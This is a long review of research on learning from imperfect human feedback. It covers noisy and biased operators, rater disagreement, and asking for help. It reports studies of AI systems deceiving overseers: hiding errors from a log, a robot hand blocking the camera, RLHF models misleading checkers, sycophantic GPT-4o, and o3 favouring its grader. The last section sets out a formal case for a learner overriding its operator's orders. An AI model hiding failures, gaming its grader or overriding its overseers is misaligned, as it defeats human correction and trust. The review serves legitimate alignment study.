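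These operators were watching recordings, and by the second viewing they could remember how the attempt ended, so the figures may not match those for live control. But a fixed correction for reaction time cannot account for a delay that changes from one viewing to the next.

Suppose, as in GAINS, that the learner loses 1 point for a takeover and earns 10 for a successful attempt. If a fast push succeeds half the time and a nervous operator stops it the other half, its average return is (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5. An ordinary value function would rank it above a slower push that reliably returns 4. GAINS instead estimates the whole spread of possible returns, and the robot chooses among several movements by comparing the average of their worse outcomes. Over the lowest 70% of outcomes, the fast push averages only 2.1 and the slow one still averages 4, so the robot tries the slow push. The policy itself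 still trains on the overall average.

In simulation, people decided when to intervene and expert programs made the corrections, which kept differences in the operators' skill out of the results. GAINS reached 94% success on a box-arranging task, 44 percentage points more than RLIF, which also penalises takeovers, and 67 more than HIL-SERL. On two easier tasks, a method based on imitation did about as well. On real robots, within an hour, GAINS exceeded 90% success at picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug. RLIF did poorly with the plug, perhaps because the operator's view was partly blocked.

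It is less clear how much of the gain came from handling inconsistent timing. Removing the cautious choice of movements cut success on the box task by 13.4 points and added 28 safety violations during training. Removing an adjustment for the size of the success reward cut success by 30.7 points, but that adjustment would probably help even with a perfectly consistent operator. The researchers did not vary how consistent the operators were, which would have been the most direct test.

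Corrections can also be more consistent in some directions than in others. In *BEE*, an operator corrected a seven-joint robot arm as it plugged in a phone charger, and the spread of the corrections was about three times as large on the most variable joint as on the steadiest. BEE predicts the operator's correction and its spread for each joint, then divides the squared distance from the predicted correction by the square of the spread. With a threefold difference in spread, the same distance counts nine times as much on the steadiest joint as on the most variable one.

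BEE succeeded in 91.2% of attempts, averaged over four tasks, against 57.5% for RL Token, the method it builds on. BEE's advantage is partly that it learns faster, since RL Token reached 96.7% on the charging task with about three times the data. When the researchers gave every joint the same weight, success was much lower on hanging up a bag of snacks but did not change on the charging task. Variation in a correction may not be an error. If several positions of a joint work equally well, an operator has no reason to choose the same one each time, and the learner can safely use any of them.

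### Standards that rise with the learner's skill

Good/bad feedback is further complicated because people often judge an action against what the learner usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this by asking people online to train a virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. In the first two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green, some saw a mediocre dog that avoided it by a long detour, and some saw a good dog that took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. People rated each step from −50 (a scolding and a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

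| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average rating of the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Mediocre | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Raters praised the same step when it was an improvement and criticised it when it was not. More ratings would only make the average more precise, and it would still combine judgements about three different dogs.

TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's score, can unlearn good behaviour when the trainer rewards it less than before. MacGlashan and colleagues taught a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. The trainer rapidly pressed the reward button many times for staying still, and the system added up the presses. When the robot later saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it drove forward.

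For example, if the predicted score is 4 for staying and 3 for driving forward, the learning rate is 0.5, and a single press is worth 1, then one press moves the prediction for staying halfway from 4 to 1, to 2.5. Driving forward now has the higher score. The trainer meant that staying was still right, but the press counted as a lower mark than before.

COACH avoids this by interpreting feedback as an advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the policy does in that state:

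A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Suppose the short route is worth 1, the detour 0.6 and the walk through the green 0. The detour has an advantage of +0.6 for a dog that always walks through the green, but −0.4 for a dog that always takes the short route. Praise for the short route should also fade as the dog learns it. If the dog otherwise takes the detour, the short route's advantage is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 when the dog takes it half the time, but only 0.04 when the dog takes it 90% of the time.

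In COACH, positive feedback always makes an action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely, so a single press of positive feedback for staying still strengthens that behaviour, however many presses came before. The trainer can therefore praise less and less without undoing what the agent has already learned.

The advantage is only a rough description of the ratings. The mediocre dog always took the detour, so the detour's advantage was zero, but people gave it an average rating of −18.3. Perhaps they wanted improvement, or were comparing the detour with the shortest route, which they had seen in the instructions. COACH does not depend on the exact standard people use, though. If the trainer adds or subtracts the same amount for every action in a state, the effect cancels on average, because the probabilities of the actions must add up to 1 and so cannot all rise or fall together.

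### Standards that drift

An operator's standard can also change for reasons unrelated to the learner, such as tiredness or a customer complaint. There is little direct evidence of how much this happens during training. Earlier experiments found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but MacGlashan and colleagues note that either fatigue or the learner's progress could explain the decline.

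Suppose an operator accepts insertions with up to 10 newtons of force in the first week, but only up to 6 in the third. An insertion at 8 newtons is then labelled good in the first week and bad in the third. Collecting ten times as many labels from both weeks would still leave the labels for such insertions evenly split. Giving recent labels more weight would help the learner follow the current standard, but it would then rely on fewer labels, so the operator's slips would affect it more.

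Comparisons are less affected by this kind of drift. The stricter operator would still prefer an insertion at 6 newtons to one at 8, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two clips' scores. But comparisons don't help if the operator's priorities change, for example if speed starts to matter more than wear on the pins. Mixing a few old clips into each session is an easy way to check whether the operator still gives the same answers.

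### How often people disagree

People often disagree when they label the same behaviour. In *SocialArena* (2026), three people judged pairs of language model responses, choosing from four possible answers. All three agreed on 39% of items, and all three gave different answers on 8%. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about 25% of turns. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between human raters on 300 pairs of responses.

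These figures are closer than they look, because larger groups of raters are less often unanimous. If every rater independently gave the usual answer 75% of the time, three raters would all give it on 42% of items and five raters on 24%.

Many of these disagreements are mild. Five raters in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) agreed only moderately on 120 pairs of answers, but in 63% of their disagreements one person chose a winner and the other called a tie. When both chose a winner, they agreed well. A system that forces raters to choose a winner loses this information and records a slight difference of opinion as a direct contradiction.

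The choice of raters matters too. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons of language model responses, each labelled by two ordinary online workers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them. On 2,885 comparisons, the experts agreed with each other and so did the workers, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these.

Experts and workers may still share the same standards. In a simple model without ties, four people who share one standard but each make mistakes 18% of the time would produce nearly as many opposite verdicts. Mistakes and real differences of opinion can look the same in a dataset, especially when each group has only two members.

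### What averaging hides

Despite these reversals, the experts' labels and the workers' labels ranked six models in the same order. Jha warns against relying much on this agreement, because switching from one group's labels to the other's typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, enough to swap models that are close together. With ten models spread over the same range, the chance of at least one change in the order would be 86%, and with twenty a change would be almost certain.

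Averaging can also make an automated judge look more reliable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with people at classifying texts. The models agreed more closely with the majority vote of three people than with the people individually, by 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Taking the majority vote removes some individual slips, but it also removes minority opinions. Jha also found that three AI judges agreed more with the online workers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 points, so anyone claiming that a judge "agrees with humans" needs to specify which humans.

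The most serious loss for a learner occurs when people want different things. Say 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. A single reward fitted to their comparisons gives short answers a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 when β = 1, and a policy that maximises this reward gives short answers to everyone. Ten million more labels would confirm the 60% figure without helping the other 40%. The reward network receives the same training signal from these labels as from one person who always wants short answers but mislabels 40% of the time, so a filter designed to correct errors may discard or reverse the minority's labels.

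The system can separate these cases only if the data identify who gave each label. It could then learn different rewards for different users, or at least show the disagreement to whoever must choose between them. Some datasets make this impossible. Jha could not use HelpSteer2, which publishes combined scores without identifying the raters, or PRISM, in which only one person rated each conversation.

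### Limits on learning from several people

Adding more people has limits, even if everyone is trying to apply the same standard. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that makes K attempts. After each one, M people say whether it was better than an attempt by a fixed reference policy. Each person's probability of preferring the learner's attempt may differ from an ideal judge's, but for each person these differences add up to at most ω over all K attempts.

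They measure success by regret, which is the learner's total shortfall compared with using the best policy from the start. For each attempt, the shortfall is the difference in the probability that the ideal judge would prefer it to the reference. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, their algorithm guarantees a regret of at most

√(K/M) + ω,

and they prove that no algorithm can guarantee much better.

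The first term comes from random variation in the answers, and adding people reduces it. With 10,000 attempts, it is 50 for four people and 10 for a hundred. The second term comes from the gap between people's standards and the ideal one. In the worst case, everyone deviates in the same way, so adding people does not reduce this term. Going from four people to a hundred then cuts the total from 60 to 20 if ω is 10, but only from 550 to 510 if ω is 500.

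Regret also depends on how the system combines the labels. A learner that pools them all and allows only for random variation can have a regret of about ω√K, up to a maximum of K. With ω = 10, that is 1,000 instead of 60. Pooling can make the learner confident in a slightly wrong estimate, so it keeps choosing behaviour that looks good only because of the error. The algorithm of Shi, Liang and colleagues gives less weight to comparisons it is still uncertain about, so that a small bias in a few unfamiliar cases cannot greatly distort the whole estimate.

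An ω of 10 over 10,000 attempts is an average deviation of only a tenth of a percentage point. An average of five percentage points, which seems modest compared with the disagreement among real raters, gives ω = 500. If the average stays at five points, ω grows in proportion to the number of attempts, and no algorithm can guarantee that the average shortfall will shrink towards zero, however long the learner trains or however many people take part.

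## Mistaken operators

Adding more labels and more people cannot remove errors that are always in the same direction, such as those of an operator whose camera angle leads them to steer every plug too far to the left.

Suppose three inspectors each judge 70% of connectors correctly. A manager has each of them judge every connector 101 times, without remembering earlier answers, and takes the majority verdict.

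| How the inspector goes wrong | One judgement | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Slips at random 30% of the time, whatever the connector | 70% right | over 99.99% right |
| Is always wrong about the same 30% of connectors | 70% right | 70% right |
| Is right 80% of the time on three quarters of the connectors and 40% of the time on the rest | 70% right | 75.5% right |

Most people probably resemble the inspector in the bottom row. On the difficult quarter of the connectors, a single judgement is right 40% of the time, but the majority verdict from repeated judgements is right only about 2% of the time. Consistency checks do not help either. Showing an operator old clips again can reveal that their standard has drifted, but an operator who always makes the same mistake will pass the test.

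### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the mistake

It might seem that a learner could discover an operator's mistakes by watching for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it cannot do so without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and all of their biases. The policy that an observer sees is

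π = p(R).

Now define an opposite planner, −p, which does for any reward what p would do for the negative of that reward. Giving this planner the opposite goal produces

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

The two minus signs cancel, so a person who pursues a goal well and a person who pursues its opposite badly can act identically. The operator who steers every plug to the left may want it at the left edge and be good at getting it there, or may want it as far from the left edge as possible and always choose the worst movement. The true explanation, that the operator wants the centre and misjudges the camera angle, fits equally well. More demonstrations would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

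When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The opposite explanation adds little more than a minus sign to each, so it is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as that the person wants nothing and follows the policy anyway, or that their only goal at each moment is to make exactly the movement they make. A realistic explanation takes a longer program because it has to specify every bias and its strength.

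This last step is an argument, not a proof, because nobody has a full description of a real person's biases. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, but that would build the answer into the choice of language.

Yet people work out each other's goals every day, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. For example, the assumption that operators usually do better than the worst available movement rules out the operator who wants the plug far from the left edge and always fails.

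An engineer can also gather more evidence, for example by asking the operator what they want or by adding a second camera. If the steering moves to the centre once the view improves, the old steering was probably a mistake. Statements and changes in steering are also behaviour, so to interpret them the engineer still has to assume that people mostly mean what they say and that better information brings their actions closer to their goals. These assumptions are much safer than assuming that the operator makes no repeated mistakes.

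### Making use of a known bias

An engineer who knows an operator's bias can correct for it, and may even learn more from that operator than from an unbiased one. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. A program observed each simulated person in small random problems and estimated which of 64 possible rewards they were pursuing. When the program knew the bias, it could infer the reward better than from perfectly rational behaviour for seven of the eight kinds, at at least one strength of the bias.

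In one example, a large reward is far away, and a smaller one nearby is worth either 1 or 0. A rational person heads for the large reward in both cases, so an observer can't learn the small reward's value from their route. A short-sighted person takes the small reward whenever it is worth 1, so the observer can tell which value it has.

The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. The program typically gave the true reward a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing, when the driver planned seven steps ahead, and about 50% when the driver planned only three. With some rewards, the driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake, while the driver who planned seven behaved much the same whatever the reward.

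The benefit disappears if the program treats the bias as random noise. Suppose it models a short-sighted person as a careful one who occasionally slips. When that person walks to the small reward, the program infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. In the random problems, this assumption could produce worse estimates than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. The standard formula for learning from comparisons makes the same assumption, since β allows for random errors but not consistent ones.

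Even when the program assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, in many cases it did much better than under the noise assumption. However, Chan and colleagues simulated one bias at a time, and a real person has a mixture of biases that nobody has fully catalogued. Their results support modelling a bias that an engineer has good reason to expect, such as a tendency to undervalue wear that appears months later.

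### When the operator cannot see everything

Some operators reason well and are still wrong every time because they cannot see what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions an early case from 2017, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to move between the object and the camera, so that people thought it was grasping it. Asking more people would not have helped, because everyone watching from that camera would have seen the same thing.

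Lang and colleagues generalise this. The operator sees an incomplete record of an attempt, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the attempt by the average value of the possibilities. With enough comparisons, the system learns these apparent values exactly, and the policy then maximises how good its work looks to the operator. The account assumes an operator who is ideal apart from the missing information and whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so real operators may well do worse.

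One of the paper's examples is a program that installs software while the operator reads a log. The program has installed a driver, worth 1 point, and can try to install a second package. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The program can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts 6 points because the operator dislikes the concealment.

If the log contains nothing about the second package, the program may have stopped after the driver, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. An operator who thinks the two equally likely values this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. If installation succeeds half the time, a program that hides errors earns an apparent

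0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5.

The table compares this with the program's other options, and with a case where success is unlikely and the operator is more suspicious.

| | Stop after the driver | Install openly | Install with errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success 50% likely: real value | 1 | **3.5** | 3.0 |
| Apparent value if the operator is 50% sure that silence hides a failure | −2 | 3.5 | **4.5** |
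| Success 10% likely: real value | **1** | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Apparent value if the operator is 90% sure that silence hides a failure | −4.4 | **−2.5** | −2.9 |

In the first case the program learns to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better than the best policy because it makes the operator overestimate its work. In the second case the program should stop, but a suspicious operator would take the silence for a hidden failure. The program therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, so that the operator can see nothing is hidden. This is overjustification, in which the policy gives up real value so that the operator doesn't underestimate it.

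Lang and colleagues prove that if each situation always produces the same record, a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these faults. In the first case, the operator could prevent the fault if they were more than five-sixths sure that silence means a hidden failure. But no level of suspicion prevents it in the second case. A hidden attempt either succeeds visibly or leaves the same log as stopping, so it always looks better. If the operator is suspicious enough to discourage hiding, the program installs openly instead.

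A better remedy is to give the learning system a model of what the operator believes when the log shows nothing. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated operators in four cases where ordinary training chose the wrong policy. The system found the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those results to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the program had suppressed errors. The operator's choices therefore gave no information about how to value the two kinds of success separately, and even a perfect model of the operator's beliefs could not supply it.

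### How training finds the judge's mistakes

A repeated mistake does more harm when a machine searches for whatever the judge likes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies this in language models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It defines sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has expressed. One way it models training pressure is to draw several answers and keep the one with the highest reward.

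Suppose 2% of a model's answers flatter the user by endorsing a false belief, and the judge always scores those answers highest. If the system draws one answer, it flatters the user 2% of the time. If it draws 50 and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the rate is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, and with 200 it is about 98%. The judge's bias is the same in each case, but it has more effect when the system selects from more answers.

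Judges' random mistakes are harder for a policy to exploit than mistakes they share, because an answer that wins by luck once is unlikely to win by luck again. Random mistakes can still do some harm if a reward network trains on too few labels, because the errors they cause in the network stay fixed while the policy trains against it. More labels reduce those errors, but the network also learns any mistake that the judges share.

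There is some evidence of this effect in language models. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a set of marketplace tasks, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

### A disputed experiment on misleading answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people checked the answers, taking up to three minutes on each, and ten students checked the programs, taking up to ten minutes on each. None of them knew whether an output came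 from the model before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward based on human verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more accurate. The story model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the checkers' own tests but still contained errors.

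In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. It also never showed the story to the reward model. Neither the model being trained nor the reward model could tell which answer was right, so being persuasive was the only way to earn reward. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on chatbot preferences, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

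They then restored the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. To separate the causes, they cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly. But the reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy, so the original result also depended on using the older model or having it answer without reasoning first.

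*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the same critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that cutting long texts is common in training, and that they hid the story from the judge to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. That concern is realistic, but the 2024 paper disclosed neither restriction and presented its training as standard practice.

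The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It better fits Lang and colleagues' account, as a case where the judge cannot see what decides the answer. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three versions and did not repeat the tests with people. They also found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short, but did not retrain the programming model, so it is unknown how much of the programming result would hold.

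### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, is a clearer example. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

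The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so their ratings can favor agreement across millions of conversations. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and did not report how much each change contributed.

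OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

But the trial relied on the same kind of user reaction as the new reward. If users like flattery, it raises their ratings both in training and in the trial, and a larger trial would only have measured their approval more precisely. The expert testers were few and their complaint was vague, but they judged the model by a different standard. OpenAI now says it will block a release over such concerns even when the user trials look good.

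### Learning what the grader wants

A model can learn to repeat what has earned approval in the past, or to work out what the grader will reward and produce it. It is hard to tell which a model has learned, for the same reason that an operator's goals are hard to infer. A model that follows the grader and one that follows the developers behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

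Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor.

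| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | When it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to side more with the grader over other authorities on style. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the versions differed much less. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just more willing to believe documents.

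The o3 versions came from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training, the grader was automated rather than human, and the size of the trend varied between evaluations. But the result matters for mistaken operators because a model that reasons about its judge could exploit an error it had never been rewarded for exploiting. It might predict the error from a description of how the judge works, whereas a model that only repeats past successes has to come across the error by chance during training.

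### Remedies for mistakes and remedies for noise

Many of the standard remedies for inconsistent feedback do nothing for a repeated mistake, and some make it worse.

| Remedy | Random slips | Repeated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| More labels from the same person | Averages them out | Makes the wrong answer more certain |
| Discarding labels that surprise the network | Often helps | May discard the few correct labels |
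| Lowering β, or allowing for random answers | Limits the damage from each slip | Weakens each label but leaves its direction wrong |
| Adding more people | Helps | Helps only if their mistakes differ |
| Giving the operator a better view | Helps little | Removes mistakes caused by missing information |
| Modelling the operator's bias or belief | Helps little | Helps if the model is roughly right and the feedback contains the missing information |
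| Checking a sample against an independent standard | Measures the error rate | Reveals the direction of the error |

The most direct remedy, where possible, is to let the human see more. A second camera would have revealed what the simulated hand was doing, and a log that always records errors would have kept the installation program's errors visible. Some consequences appear only later. OpenAI's first statement about GPT-4o, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. To address this problem, *RLHS* (2025) shows judges a simulation of what would happen after the user followed the advice, before they rate it. In simulations of three advisory tasks and in experiments with people, this produced more useful advice than immediate ratings did, and satisfaction stayed high. The method requires an accurate simulation, and a single simulated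 outcome may not be enough when consequences unfold over several stages.

If the operator's view can't be improved, the learning system can at least avoid misreading the feedback. Suppose an operator approves an installation after seeing a clean log, but the complete record contains a suppressed error. A reward network trained on the complete record and that approval may learn that suppressed errors are good. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes training the network only on what the operator saw, then applying it to the complete record. Having learned from visible failures that failure is bad, the network should then give low reward to hidden failures too. The proposal is still theoretical and depends on the network generalising in this way.

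Automatic detectors may also miss these mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had previously identified flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF-trained model.

An independent check can work without anyone understanding the operator's bias in advance. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many low-effort judgements based on a partial view with a few high-effort ones based on a full view. For the plug robot, an engineer might run an electrical test on 200 insertions the operator approved. If 30 fail, about 15% of approvals are wrong, give or take five percentage points. The failures may also have something in common, such as a plug resting against the left edge. A second person watching the same camera would be a much weaker check, because they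 would probably approve the same 30 faulty insertions.

The engineer has to repeat the audit on the current policy's output during training, and more often when the policy is changing quickly. In the example of the flattering answers, an engineer who checked 200 answers before selection would find about four that flatter the user. After the system starts keeping the best of 50, the same check would find about 127.

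## When the learner should ask, obey, override or do without the operator

An audit may show that 15% of an operator's approvals are wrong, but the learner still has to respond to the next instruction without knowing whether it is good. It could ask for help only when it seems to need help, obey every instruction, or override those it judges mistaken. An engineer could also replace the operator with a program. Each option assumes something about who knows what, and fails when that assumption is wrong.

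### Asking for help

An operator who decides when to step in has to watch the robot all the time. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) instead had the robot call the operator when it reached a state that was new to it or risky.

To detect new states, the system trains several copies of the policy on different samples of the operator's data and compares the movements they propose. If the copies disagree, the state is probably unlike anything in the data. To detect risky states, the system uses a value function to estimate the robot's chance of completing the task from its current state. The robot needs both signals because a familiar state, such as a ring wedged against the side of a peg, can be hard to recover from, and the risk estimate is unreliable in unfamiliar states.

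The operator sets a budget for calls, such as 1% of steps. The robot calls the operator when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold, and the system sets each threshold so that 1% of the states seen so far would exceed it. The total can therefore reach twice the budget. In a simulated test, novelty triggered a call on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. After a call, the operator keeps control until the robot's proposed movements are close to the operator's own and the risk is below its usual level. This stops control from passing rapidly back and forth.

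In that test, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The finished policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger, in which the operator chooses when to take over. With only one of the two signals, the policy succeeded in 49. On a real surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, the two methods succeeded in 12 and 10 of 15 attempts respectively, too close to distinguish from chance.

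Asking did not clearly save work for an operator with a single robot. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden as the number of handovers multiplied by the time each one takes, including the time lost in switching. Per successful attempt, ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 handovers and 43.6 steps of human control, and HG-DAgger needed 1.49 handovers and 20.3 steps. If switching costs L steps, the two burdens are equal when

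0.88L + 43.6 = 1.49L + 20.3,

which gives L ≈ 38. Below that, ThriftyDAgger was more work by this measure, although the measure leaves out the time HG-DAgger's operator spends watching. The extra human data may also explain part of ThriftyDAgger's higher success rate.

The benefit was clearer when ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session, against 5.1 when people had to watch all three and choose when to step in. People also intervened less often (7.9 times against 10.6) and could play a card-matching game between requests for help.

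This rule assumes that the robot can detect when it needs help and has time to wait for it. If the operator's data trained every copy of the policy to make the same wrong movement, their outputs will match and the robot may not request help, much as the programs that routed questions to people missed confident mistakes. In the simulation, the robots stood idle for only about 26 of 350 steps, but a robot holding a slipping part may not have that long.

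### Asking less and less often

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies whether a learner can gradually stop asking for help and still avoid irreversible mistakes. At each step, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner's overall chance of safety is the product of these probabilities, so small risks compound. A learner that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without catastrophe.

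The learner's loss is the mentor's overall chance of safety minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want both this loss and the share of steps on which the learner asks a question to shrink to zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

There is a proof that no method can both ask for help rarely and stay nearly as safe as the mentor in every environment. For example, there might be 10,000 kinds of situation, each with its own safe action, where knowing one safe action tells the learner nothing about the others. A learner that asks about only a few kinds has to guess on the rest. If a wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, and never more than 1 in 20,000, a learner that guesses wrong half the time over a million steps has about a four in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe. A mentor who knew the safe actions would certainly avoid it.

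Both goals become achievable under these conditions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy and answers every question with the action that policy would take.
- Experience carries over between similar situations. If the learner reuses the mentor's answer from a nearby situation, the added risk is at most a constant times the distance between the two.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known family that a machine could learn in an ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. (For some families, the situations must also vary enough that an opponent can't keep choosing the hardest ones.)
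- The learner can measure how far a new situation is from those it has asked about.

The method resembles ThriftyDAgger's novelty signal. The learner keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and updates the weights by asking the mentor questions at random moments, which limits how often it is wrong. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also checks before acting whether the mentor has ever chosen the same action in a similar situation, and asks if not.

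The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If n numbers describe each situation, then after T steps the limit on the loss falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the limit on the rate of questions as T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. Halving the limit on the rate of questions takes 64 times as many steps when n = 1, and 2⁴² (about 4.4 trillion) times as many when n = 10. A camera image contains far more than ten numbers. These are worst-case limits, so a real learner might stop asking much sooner.

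*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward. It describes a learner facing two untried actions, one of which leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low one. The learner can't find the better action by experimenting, because its first try is final, but it can find it by asking a single question. The extended method still needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and Plaut and colleagues say it is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

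Both guarantees compare the learner with its mentor, so if the mentor regularly takes a dangerous shortcut, a learner that takes it too does no worse by this standard.

### Obeying and overriding

A learner can do better than its operator only if it sometimes departs from the operator's instructions. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a game in which the operator orders an action in each round and the learner decides whether to carry it out. Each action has features, such as speed and force, and its value is a weighted sum of them. The operator knows the weights but sometimes gives a poor order, and the learner has to estimate the weights from the orders.

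The autonomy advantage is the expected reward from the learner's choice minus the expected reward from following the order. It is zero for a learner that always obeys. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible learner obeys every order if and only if the operator is rational, meaning the operator always orders the best action. In that case, any weights that fit all the orders so far also make the latest order the best choice. If the operator sometimes errs, the learner eventually estimates the weights accurately enough to detect the errors, and it gets more reward by overriding them.

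Suppose the operator wants either gentle or fast insertions, and the learner starts with even odds between them. An insertion of the kind the operator wants is worth 1, and the other kind is worth 0. The operator gives the right order 80% of the time. The first two orders are "gentle" and the third is "fast". Each order shifts the odds by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4 towards the kind it names, so the odds in favour of gentle go from 1 to 4, to 16, and back to 4. After the third order there is still an 80% chance that the operator wants gentle insertions, so overriding that order gives an average reward of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for obeying it.

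The table averages over all the orders that such an operator might give.

| How often the operator's order is right | Advantage on the third order | Advantage in the long run | Share of orders obeyed in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 80% | 0.096 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 60% | 0.048 | 0.4 | 60% |

A learner can gain more by overriding a less reliable operator, but the gain takes longer to arrive because each order is weaker evidence of what the operator wants. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features.

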